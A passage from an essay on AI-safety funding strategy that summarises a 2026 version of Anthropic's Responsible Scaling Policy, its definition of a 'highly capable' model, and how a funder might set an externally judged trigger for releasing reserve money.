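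Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps a narrower condition. The company will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained if it has or is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Karnofsky's escape clause released a developer from its commitment when an uncommitted rival came close. Anthropic's stricter commitment now applies only when the company is clearly ahead or in other specified circumstances involving competitors. Most of its other safety goals are public targets that it will grade itself on. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate oversight body.

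A funder might want to borrow the definition of "highly capable", because it comes close to measuring arrival. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research. The policy allows the company to act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one. A funder that waited to observe the doubling would probably release its reserve too late, since in Ord's version of the deadline, AI is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

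A funder's trigger should be easier to keep than Anthropic's pledge, because releasing a reserve doesn't hand the lead to a competitor, and a false alarm makes spending somewhat less efficient rather than setting development back by years. The funder can make the rule more reliable by having someone outside the organisation judge whether the trigger has been met, and by stating what happens if the evidence is unclear. For example, if the threshold is a 25% probability of short timelines, the funder could release the first part of the money unless the judge is confident that the probability is still below 25%.
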